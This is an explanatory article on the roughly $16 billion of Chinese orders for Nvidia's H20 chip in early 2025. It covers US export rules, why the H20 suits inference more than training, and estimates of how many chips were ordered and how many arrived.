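# China's orders for Nvidia H20 chips after DeepSeek: what the demand showed about AI training and deployment

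## The chip, the export rules and three explanations for the orders

The H20 is an artificial-intelligence chip that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. Nvidia introduced it in late 2023, after the United States had cut off exports of Nvidia's better chips to China, and in early 2025 it was the strongest AI chip the company could legally sell there. In the first months of that year, Chinese technology companies ordered about $16 billion of H20s. The orders came soon after two widely noticed model releases by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement that effectively banned H20 sales to China. The US government reversed that policy in July, and Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

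A company could order the same chips to train a new model, to run existing models for customers, or to store until they are needed, so an order alone doesn't show what the chips are for. In 2025, analysts drew quite different conclusions about Chinese AI depending on which of these uses they assumed.

### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for calculating with them. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction less wrong. Later stages adjust them further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts problems and the software reinforces whatever led to good answers.

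Inference means running the trained model, whose parameters no longer change. When a user types a question, the model calculates a reply one fragment of text at a time.

A large pretraining run is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Those chips must constantly exchange results, so they sit together in one cluster with fast connections. Inference consists of many small jobs, which a company can spread over several sites. The size of a training run depends on the developer's ambitions, while the volume of inference rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. Training benefits from raw computing speed, which is the H20's weakness. Generating text often has to wait for data from the chip's own memory, so it benefits from the H20's high memory bandwidth.

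Training and inference overlap. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a deployed model can generate synthetic data, which developers use to improve the next one. Reinforcement learning also involves inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. And from late 2024 developers were releasing "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and do better with more computing power per answer. So a firm that buys chips only to run models may also be helping to train one.

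### The export rules, 2022 to 2024

The American restrictions on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, justified them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by arguing that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Its rule put certain high-performance chips on the control list. It also required a licence for items destined for a supercomputer in China, so whether a chip needed a licence could depend on its use as well as its specifications.

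The controls also had a broader aim. At a briefing six days later, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau tied them to the wish of Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The concern about weapons depends heavily on who the buyer is, but any large addition to China's computing power affects the lead, including one that an internet company makes to run a chatbot.

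The first rules controlled a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds at once, one for total processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to each other. Nvidia could therefore keep the processing power and comply by slowing the interconnect, which it did. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how this happened so quickly. Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on the A100, its leading chip at the time. The interconnect speed fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H800, the version of the newer H100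 for China, required some minor re-engineering.

American officials had expected that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. The administration understood its mistake by December 2022, former officials told CSIS, but did not correct it until October 2023. During that year Chinese firms bought A800s and H800s in very large numbers, though no exact count is public. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China over the period, but that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

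On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rules by dropping interconnect speed as a test (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. The density test stopped companies from getting round the performance limit by selling many small chips that together matched a large one. The H800 fell under the new rule, so Nvidia could no longer sell it in China.

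Neither threshold covered memory. In November 2023 Nvidia responded by announcing the H20, a version of the H100 with far less computing power but plenty of fast memory. RAND puts its computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, calls the H20 ill-suited to training large models and ideal for inference. Regulators had shaped the product by limiting computing power, which mattered most for training, so a chip that complied was almost certain to be relatively better at something else.

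In December 2024 Washington restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory units that manufacturers package with AI chips. The new controls did not cover the H20, although it contains such memory. In February 2025 RAND called this a gap and urged the government to close it. RAND also noted that reports of the memory ban had circulated since July 2024, five months before the ban took effect, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

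### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had acquired more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 2,000 H800s would take about 58 days to do that much work.

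That figure spread worldwide, often without its qualifications. It covers the computation for the model itself but not the earlier research, the failed experiments or the purchase of the hardware. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher quoted by CSIS, considers the final training run a very poor guide to a model's real cost. Still, the engineering was real, and American researchers soon reproduced some of the results.

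On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a reasoning model. It published the parameters so other companies could run R1 on their own chips, and charged about 4 per cent of the price of o1, OpenAI's comparable model. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's American store. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether companies would still need so many chips.

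The Chinese orders for H20s suggested that cheaper models would lead to more chip purchases, which might happen for two separate reasons. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that developers put their savings back into training smarter models. On that view, a Chinese laboratory that had just seen what V3 achieved would want a bigger cluster. The other reason is that cloud providers and app makers can offer their customers a good, cheap and freely available model, and serving those customers takes chips even if the firm never trains a model itself.

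The entries below give the main events after DeepSeek's releases. The Congressional Research Service covers the H20 decisions in the report already named, and the decisions on the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The source for the last entry is Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of a Financial Times report.

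- **February 2025:** Chinese technology companies step up their H20 orders.
- **April 2025:** The US government requires a licence for H20 exports to China.
- **July 2025:** Nvidia announces that it has assurances of receiving licences.
- **August 2025:** Washington approves H20 sales, while Beijing discourages purchases.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
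- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department begins case-by-case licensing of the H200.
- **August 2026:** News breaks that small batches of H200s have entered mainland China.

### Three explanations

One explanation of the early 2025 orders is that one company, or a few with state encouragement, wanted to train a frontier model, could not legally buy anything better than the H20, and bought large numbers of them to make up for the chip's lower speed. If so, a large share of the chips should have ended up in one place or a few, with the networking needed to run a single job across them.

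Another explanation is deployment in commercial products. Internet companies were putting DeepSeek's models and their own into search engines, chat apps and cloud services, and they needed chips to handle the traffic. If deployment drove the orders, one would expect many companies to buy chips, install them in many data centres, and buy more as use rose.

The remaining explanation is that companies bought early because they expected a ban. Washington had already blocked sales to China of the A100 and then the H800, so they could reasonably suppose that the H20 would be next. If so, they ordered in February what they would otherwise have ordered in the autumn or the following year. Orders should then have exceeded what the buyers could install at once, and slumped afterwards even without a ban.

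All three explanations can be partly true. Fear of a ban affects when a firm buys chips, but the firm still plans to use them for training, deployment or both. A company might need 60,000 chips this year for its chatbot but order 100,000 because it fears it will get none next year. It might run customer traffic on most of them by day and lend the idle ones to its research team at night. This company wanted H20s for deployment, ordered 40,000 of them early because it feared a ban, and also uses some for training. One can hope to estimate how much each motive contributed across many companies, whose mixes of motives differed.

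The mix of training and deployment matters to a government watching a rival because it affects both what the government should expect and how it should respond. A concentrated training effort would point to a more capable Chinese model within perhaps a year, and it might bring the chips under the rule on supercomputers. Deployment would point to existing abilities spreading through the economy, which is not necessarily less worrying. Rhodium Group says a shortage of inference capacity was arguably the more immediate limit on China's AI ambitions, given Beijing's drive to put AI into manufacturing and logistics, and that the H20 would relieve it. An official might therefore allow sales for deployment if concerned only about frontier models, but not if concerned about the overall lead in AI.

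If much of the $16 billion in orders was next year's demand, placed early because buyers expected a ban, anyone who treats the orders as a measure of growth will overestimate how fast China's need for computing was rising. The threat of a ban would also have helped cause the surge that is then used to argue for the ban. Stockpiled chips weaken the restriction once it takes effect, so the time between the first rumour of a rule and its effective date is itself a policy question.

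### Evidence that can tell them apart

Intelligence analysts often face this sort of problem, and one of them, Richards Heuer, described a method for it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that analysts usually go wrong by picking the answer that seems most likely, looking for evidence that supports it, and stopping when they find plenty. They don't notice that most of the same evidence would support the other answers equally well. Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe the method as a guard against this confirmation bias.

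Heuer's procedure has eight steps. The analyst first lists all the reasonable hypotheses, then the evidence and arguments, including the absence of things one would expect to see. In the third and most important step, the analyst makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one item of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis. The analyst drops items that fit every hypothesis equally, then judges the hypotheses, mainly by looking for evidence against each one. In the remaining steps, the analyst tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and names future events that would change the judgement.

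An item's diagnostic value determines whether it stays in the table. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one.

A number can express the same idea. For each hypothesis, ask how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, and divide one probability by the other:

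likelihood ratio = P(observation if A is true) ÷ P(observation if B is true)

The updated odds of A against B are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds between "most of these chips are for training" and "most of these chips are for deployment", then learns of a record order. The analyst estimates that such an order had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the buyers mainly wanted to train models, and the same chance if they mainly wanted to deploy them. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay even. The analyst then learns that most of the chips went to a single site with the equipment to join them into one cluster. If this had a 60 per cent chance under training and a 15 per cent chance under deployment, the ratio is 4, the odds move to four to one, and the probability of training rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

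The percentages are invented, and in practice nobody knows them to within ten points, but the first half of the example does not depend on their exact values. The record order deserved its headlines, but we would expect one under any of the three explanations, so its size does not help us choose between them. The same would be true of an order twice as large, unless one of the explanations could not easily account for so many chips.

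DeepSeek's own hardware is a real example of the difference. The laboratory stated that it had trained V3 on H800s, but sceptics suspected that it had used H100s, which it could not lawfully have obtained. The statement is weak evidence, since a laboratory with illegal H100s would have good reason to say the same. CSIS reports a better argument from the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who says that many of DeepSeek's engineering innovations compensate for slow connections between chips. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to develop these techniques if it had been using H100s. CSIS adds that this does not establish that DeepSeek owned only H800s.

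Public statements about the H20 deserve the same suspicion. A Chinese buyer who planned to train a frontier model in early 2025 had good reason to talk about chatbots instead, and Nvidia had good reason to call the H20 an inference chip however its customers used it. Heuer also warns against treating an unproven hypothesis as disproved, particularly when someone may be hiding something. Nobody outside China had seen a giant H20 training cluster, but this is evidence against one only to the extent that outsiders would have been likely to see it.

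## What the H20 does well and badly

The H20 is, roughly speaking, poor at training and good at inference, so people commonly argued in 2025 that the companies ordering it must have wanted it for inference. But inference consists of two jobs, reading the user's prompt and writing the answer. The H20 is good only at writing the answer, and it beats the H100 at that mainly when it serves few users at once.

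### The specifications

The usual unit of computing power is the teraflop, a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so the table gives separate figures for 16-bit (two-byte) and 8-bit (one-byte) numbers. Link speed is how fast chips in the same server exchange data.

| | H20 | H800 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing power (teraflops) | 148 | 989 | 989 | 990 |
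| 8-bit computing power (teraflops) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Link speed (GB per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |

The H20 and H800 columns come from *Together with SGLang* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs very large clusters of H20s. The other columns come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Lenovo Press's H200 specifications and Cisco's copy of Nvidia's H100 datasheet.

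The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but 19 per cent more memory bandwidth. In 16-bit calculations it is slower than the A100, a 2020 chip that reaches 312 teraflops.

Published comparisons of these chips often mistakenly mix two different figures for computing power. Nvidia's datasheets list a second, doubled figure that applies only if half the numbers in a calculation are zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200's computing power at 13 times the H20's, but it compares the H200's doubled figure (3,958) with the H20's ordinary one (296). The ratio of the ordinary figures is 1,979 ÷ 296, or 6.7.

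The same ratio converts H20s into H100-equivalents. At 16 bits, 989 ÷ 148 is also 6.7, so 100,000 H20s count as about 15,000 H100s. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,400 H20s to finish its V3 run in the same 58 days as 2,000 H800s, not counting the added difficulty of coordinating so many chips. The conversion holds only for work limited by computing power. Measured by memory bandwidth, 100,000 H20s equal 119,000 H100s.

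Although the H20 is heavily restricted, Nvidia gave it the H100's full link speed of 900 GB per second, because the 2023 rules no longer limited link speed. This helps with both training and inference. The speed between servers depends on their network cards, which the server's builder chooses. Ant's H20 servers have four cards of 400 gigabits per second, and its H800 servers have eight. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company StepFun, assumes eight cards for both.

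### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in a document of 4,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and gets a 500-token summary. The model has 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it takes up 60 GB and fits on one chip of either kind. It performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, or about 60 billion operations per token.

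The chip first processes the prompt, a phase that engineers call prefill. All 4,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel. It fetches each parameter from memory once and applies it to every token. This requires 240 trillion operations, which at peak speed take the H20 1.6 seconds and the H100 0.24 seconds. Fetching the parameters takes only 0.015 seconds on the H20 and 0.018 seconds on the H100, so the H20's faster memory makes no noticeable difference.

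The chip then generates the answer, a phase called decode. It has to generate the tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, and for every token it must fetch all 60 GB again. On the H20, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.4 milliseconds and the fetching takes 15. The H100 does the arithmetic nearly seven times as fast, but this hardly matters because its fetching takes 18 milliseconds. The H20 therefore generates 67 tokens per second, compared with 56 for the H100.

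The H20 takes 9.1 seconds for the whole request and the H100 takes 9.2. The H20 is 1.4 seconds slower on the prompt but makes up slightly more than that on the answer. No real system reaches these speeds, which assume that each chip runs at its limit and that nothing else takes time. Still, the example shows how a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's computing power can handle a request in about the same time.

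### The balance point

Engineers describe this trade-off with a quantity called arithmetic intensity, which Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, define as the number of arithmetic operations per byte that the chip reads from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes read

Each chip has a balance point, the intensity at which its arithmetic and its memory take equally long:

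balance point = peak operations per second ÷ memory bandwidth

- **H20:** 148 ÷ 4.0 = 37 operations per byte
- **H100 and H800:** 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295
- **H200:** 990 ÷ 4.8 = 206

A job whose intensity is below the balance point is memory-bound, so extra computing power doesn't speed it up. Above that point, the job is compute-bound and extra bandwidth doesn't help.

In the example, the chip reads two bytes for each parameter and performs two operations with that parameter for every token. The intensity therefore equals the number of tokens the chip processes together. This is 4,000 for the prompt, far above every balance point in the list, and 1 for the answer, far below all of them.

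The intensity of 1 assumes a single user. A company with many users runs their requests as a batch, fetching each parameter once and applying it to one new token for every user. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) shows that, for layers with 16-bit weights, the intensity equals the number of sequences the chip is generating at once. So computing power starts to limit the H20 at a batch of about 37, and the H100 at about 295. Storing the numbers in 8 bits changes neither batch size, because it doubles both the operations per byte and the balance points, which rise to 74 and 591.

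With the same 30-billion-parameter model, the limits on generation are as follows.

| Users in the batch | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 56 | 119% |
| 37 | 2,470 | 2,070 | 119% |
| 64 | 2,470 | 3,570 | 69% |
| 128 | 2,470 | 7,150 | 35% |
| 220 | 2,470 | 12,280 | 20% |
| 300 | 2,470 | 16,480 | 15% |

The H20 loses its lead over the H100 at a batch size of about 44. With larger batches, the H100's advantage grows until that chip also reaches the limit of its computing power.

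Tests support the top of the table. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares a 141 GB H20 with the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip. The B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak computing power for the number formats in use, but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. When serving one user, the B300 generated text 1.42 times as fast as the H20.

Even in generation, speed depends on more than bandwidth. In the tests reported in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, a smaller Nvidia chip, the L40S, ran most of the small calculations in generation faster than an H100, although the H100 has more than twice the bandwidth. The calculations were too small to keep the H100's many processing units busy.

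### Twenty per cent faster, or 20 per cent as fast

Two claims about the H20's inference performance circulated widely during the export debate. They differ by a factor of six and seem irreconcilable. In November 2023, before the chip went into mass production, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). It reported that one of Nvidia's new China chips was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference", and its headline names the H20. In 2025, Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that the H20 had "only 20%" of the H100's inference capability.

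SemiAnalysis's figure fits the case where a chip generates text for few users at once. There, the H20's higher bandwidth alone makes it 19 per cent faster than the H100. *Ban the H20*, Somala's essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the H20's advantage at 20 per cent more tokens per second at peak and 25 per cent less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes". Others tend to omit that condition when they repeat the claim. IFP, a think tank that urged Washington to block the 2025 orders, wrote only that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference.

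Nikkei did not say which workload it meant, but at least two would fit. One is generating text for many users at once, since the H20 falls to 20 per cent of the H100's speed at a batch of about 220. On a single chip the conversations would have to be short, because the model leaves only 20 GB free on an H100. The other is a service with long prompts and short answers. If a company uses the model to sort documents, with 4,000 tokens in and ten out, the H20 takes 1.8 seconds per document and the H100 takes 0.4, so the H20 runs at 24 per cent of the H100's speed even for one user.

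Nikkei also put the H20 at roughly a tenth of the H100 for training. The ratio based on the specifications is 15 per cent, or 7.5 per cent if one mistakenly uses the doubled figure for the H100. Nikkei's figure might be a rounded guess that allows for the performance lost when a training job has to be spread over many more chips.

Both claims about inference can therefore be true of the same model on the same two chips, but tests with DeepSeek's models suggest that each is too extreme as a description of a busy commercial service. Ant measured 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second on servers with eight H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 50,300 and 17,400 for eight H100s, using the same open-source serving software and prompts of about the same length. The H20 reached about a third of the H100's speed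 in both processing input and generating output. The comparison is loose because the H100 tests came four months earlier, used larger groups of servers, and simulated one technique that speeds up generation.

The H20's lower rental price may make up for its lower speed. StepFun's report gives cloud rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek's H800s each average 1,850 output tokens per second. Ant gets 714 from an H20 in its cheapest and slowest class of service. The H20 therefore produces 39 per cent of the output for 40 per cent of the rent, so a token costs about the same on either chip.

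### Long conversations and DeepSeek's compressed cache

The 30-billion-parameter example left out attention, the part of a model that relates each new token to the text before it. To avoid recalculating intermediate results for every earlier token, the chip stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the conversation. The chip reads the whole cache again for each token it generates.

Batching does not make attention less memory-bound. All users share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache, so a larger batch means proportionally more cache to read. *PAPI* (2025) shows that, for a 30-billion-parameter model on an A100, a larger batch raises the number of operations per byte in the layers with weights but not in attention. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that ordinary attention performs about 1 operation per byte, which suits the H20 very well. Longer conversations make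 a larger share of the work memory-bound, so the H20 keeps more of its lead even with many users. Its 96 GB of memory also holds more conversations than the H100's 80 GB.

Most recent models share some of the cache among attention heads, the parallel units that each compare the new token with the earlier text. Sharing raises the intensity somewhat. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, for example, reaches 32 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache, still well below the H20's 8-bit balance point of 74.

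DeepSeek went much further with "latent attention", which compresses what the model keeps about each token into a single vector that all the heads share and use as both key and value. Somala says this shrinks the cache by more than 90 per cent. The heads still do their calculations, so the chip performs far more operations on each byte it fetches. StepFun's report puts the intensity at 512 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache, which is slightly under the H800's balance point of 591 and seven times the H20's balance point.

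The effect on cost is large. StepFun calculated the cost of attention per million generated tokens, using the rental prices above and assuming each chip runs at its theoretical limit.

| Model and length of context | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, 8,000 tokens | $0.054 | $0.135 |
| Qwen3 235B, 32,000 tokens | $0.185 | $0.527 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8,000 tokens | $0.128 | $0.054 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32,000 tokens | $0.460 | $0.197 |

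The H20 is the cheaper chip for Alibaba's model but the more expensive one for DeepSeek's, by a factor of more than two in each case. DeepSeek's model costs more on the H20 because DeepSeek designed it around H800s.

Somala argues that very long contexts remain memory-bound even with the compressed cache, which would restore the H20's advantage. StepFun's analysis suggests otherwise, because operations and bytes grow together as the context lengthens, so the ratio of operations to bytes stays at 512. This kind of attention is barely memory-bound on an H800 and is compute-bound on an H20 at any length.

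Another feature of DeepSeek's design, though, works in the H20's favour. The model is a "mixture of experts". In most layers it sends each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, so a token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) calculated the effect for a group of 16 H20s. With 64 users, the tokens together use about 87 per cent of the experts. The chips have to fetch nearly the whole model, but each token needs arithmetic for only a small fraction of it, so the chips stay memory-bound with more users. Computing power becomes the limit at about 670 users rather than 37, or at about 225 once Liu counts attention over contexts of 8,000 tokens.

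Memory may fill up before that. In one common arrangement, every chip holds the caches of all the users, which limits the 16 H20s to about 70 users. Dividing the users among the chips raises the limit to about 644. Ant does this, running 32 to 48 users per chip in its two slower classes of service, or 512 to 768 per group of 16. It reports that the gains from larger batches taper off as computation and communication saturate, much as Liu's arithmetic would suggest.

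The comparison is simpler for reading the prompt. Liu estimates that 16 H20s running at half their peak speed need at least 256 milliseconds to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens, compared with 38 milliseconds for 16 H100s. By this estimate the H20s take 6.7 times as long, which matches the full gap in peak speed between the two chips.

The H20 was therefore acceptable but not ideal for DeepSeek's models, and it was better suited to models like Alibaba's. Companies have still continued to use it for DeepSeek's models. LMSYS, which served the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20s, reported in August 2026 that the chips were still widely deployed.

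### What the choice of chip can show

By StepFun's figures, an arithmetic operation costs 2.7 times as much on an H20 as on an H800, but a byte of memory traffic costs a third as much. A company that could buy any Nvidia chip would therefore train on H800s and generate text on H20s, so if it ordered H20s, that would be strong evidence that it planned to deploy models.

Chinese companies did not have that choice in early 2025, when the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could legally sell them. IFP found no chip on sale in China from a non-American supplier, including Huawei, that could match it for inference. A firm would have ordered H20s whether it wanted to serve a chatbot or pretrain a frontier model in China on legally bought chips, though it would have ordered more for pretraining. Some firms did train models on H20s. The orders are therefore very weak evidence of which use buyers had in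 mind.

The H20 orders are probably slight evidence of demand for deployment rather than training, because many of the buyers already owned better chips for training. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong quoted by Nikkei, said that many large models relied on H100s and H800s that companies had bought earlier. A company with both H800s and H20s would sensibly keep the H800s for training and use the new H20s to serve customers' requests. The strength of this evidence depends on how many H800s each company had and whether they were already fully in use.

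The H20's strength in generating text is useful for training models as well as serving customers. StepFun, which builds models itself, lists faster reinforcement learning among the benefits of cheaper generation. A laboratory could therefore buy H20s to generate text as part of training.

The details of an order would be better evidence than the chip's name of whether the buyer planned to train or deploy models. A buyer who paid for the 141 GB version probably wanted it for generating answers, where memory limits the number of users. LMSYS used that version for generating answers and the 96 GB version for reading prompts. Eight fast network cards per server instead of four would suggest jobs that span many servers, such as large training runs, although big deployments of mixture-of-experts models also send a lot of traffic between servers.

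## How many chips were ordered and how many arrived

Chinese companies wanted roughly 1.3 million H20s in early 2025, and Nvidia delivered about 380,000 before the licence requirement stopped shipments. Both numbers are estimates made by dividing dollar amounts by an approximate price, not published counts. Some of the dollar amounts came from journalists' anonymous sources and others from Nvidia's accounts, and they cover different periods. Commentators at the time often treated orders and deliveries as the same thing.

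### The 2024 baseline

The H20 became widely available in China in April 2024, and clients received their chips little more than a month after ordering, according to the South China Morning Post. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s that year, for more than $12 billion. Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025) credits the 1 million figure to SemiAnalysis. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, gives the same number as its own estimate in *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025).

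Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check. In its *Methodology* for counting AI chips, the research group Epoch AI attributes to the H20 about 13 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue from the period when the chip was on sale. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, that comes to $13 billion, or 1.09 million chips at Epoch's average price of $12,200. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch took its price partly from the same press reports.

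Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a compilation of company figures, puts Nvidia's total revenue from China in that fiscal year at $17.1 billion. The H20 made up about 70 per cent of this, and the rest came from gaming chips and other products. Ordinary H20 sales were therefore about a million chips a year, or about $1 billion a month.

### Reports of the orders

The first report of a surge in orders gave no quantities. On 25 February 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited six people who attributed rising orders to DeepSeek. Two of them said that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders.

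In March, H3C, one of China's largest server makers, told clients in a notice that its H20 stock was nearly gone, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. According to the notice, H3C expected new shipments by mid-April, was uncertain about supply after 20 April, and would give priority to stable, long-term customers whose orders carried higher profit margins. After Reuters published the story, H3C denied that it or any of its departments had issued the notice.

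Reuters had seen the document, but the denial makes it weak evidence on its own. A distributor of AI servers gave Reuters better evidence of a shortage. Suppliers had promised the distributor H20s, then said at the time of purchase that they had already sold them at higher prices. But a shortage doesn't show how large demand was, since normal order volumes and a late delivery could also cause one.

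The $16 billion figure comes from The Information, an American technology news site. It reported on 2 April that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least that much worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. This was more than Nvidia had earned from the H20 in all of 2024.

After the licence requirement took effect, one source told Nikkei Asia that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May. Another source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion, of which Nvidia had shipped "several billion" before the restriction.

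Nikkei's $12 billion and The Information's $16 billion almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count many orders twice. If both figures are about right, the three companies placed about 75 per cent of the orders. *China AI* (Lin, Rasgon and Zhu, 2025), from the brokerage Bernstein, similarly estimates that the same three companies and Baidu accounted for over 80 per cent of H20 demand in 2024.

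### Nvidia's accounts

On 28 May, Nvidia (2025) published its results for the quarter from 27 January to 27 April. The US government had told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia reported separate amounts for the H20s it sold before that date, those it then could not ship, and the H20 sales it expected to lose in the following quarter. The last column converts these amounts into numbers of chips at $12,000 each.

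| | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sold before 9 April | $4.6 billion | 383,000 |
| Not shipped by 27 April | $2.5 billion | 208,000 |
| Lost sales, 28 April to late July | $8.0 billion | 667,000 |
| Total | $15.1 billion | 1,258,000 |

Nvidia's total is within 6 per cent of the $16 billion that The Information reported, which makes the press report more credible. But the close match is partly luck, because The Information counted orders placed between January and March, while Nvidia counted what it delivered or planned to deliver by late July, regardless of when customers had ordered it.

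The $4.6 billion is the most certain figure, since Nvidia booked it as revenue and repeated it in a filing a year later. The $8 billion is less certain. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), named for the company's fiscal year, chief financial officer Colette Kress first described it as orders Nvidia had planned for the quarter, and later as "a possibility". One analyst on the call said it was about $3 billion more than most people had expected. If the true figure was $5 billion, the total falls to $12.1 billion and the delivered share rises from 30 to 38 per cent.

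The total could also be too low. Kress said that Nvidia would also be unable to fill orders beyond the quarter ending in July, but she did not give their value. Lin and colleagues estimated that the ban would cost Nvidia about $16.8 billion in H20 sales over calendar 2025, $6.3 billion more than the $10.5 billion in the accounts.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge because of the rule. Its quarterly report divides the charge into $1.9 billion for H20 inventory and $2.6 billion for commitments to suppliers. The charge reflects Nvidia's costs rather than the value of the lost orders, since customers would have paid considerably more for the finished chips.

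The licence requirement explains only part of the gap between orders and deliveries. Without it, Nvidia would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s by 27 April, or 44 per cent of the $16 billion ordered. The remaining orders were for later delivery. Nvidia also planned to sell faster at the end of the quarter. It sold $4.6 billion in the first 72 days, or $64 million a day, and planned to sell $2.5 billion in the last 19 days, or $132 million a day. That fits the disputed H3C notice that new shipments were due by mid-April.

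### From dollars to chips

Nvidia does not publish a price for the H20. In early 2024 it charged distributors between $12,000 and $15,000 per card, according to The Standard's *New Nvidia AI chip to match Huawei on price*. Epoch assumes a 2025 price of $10,000 to $13,000, averaging about $11,400. Nikkei's figures of just over $12 billion and about a million chips imply a little more than $12,000 per chip, although the two figures came from different sources.

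| Price per chip | Delivered ($4.6 billion) | Wanted, by Nvidia's accounts ($15.1 billion) | Wanted, by The Information ($16 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 460,000 | 1,510,000 | 1,600,000 |
| $11,400 | 404,000 | 1,325,000 | 1,404,000 |
| $12,000 | 383,000 | 1,258,000 | 1,333,000 |
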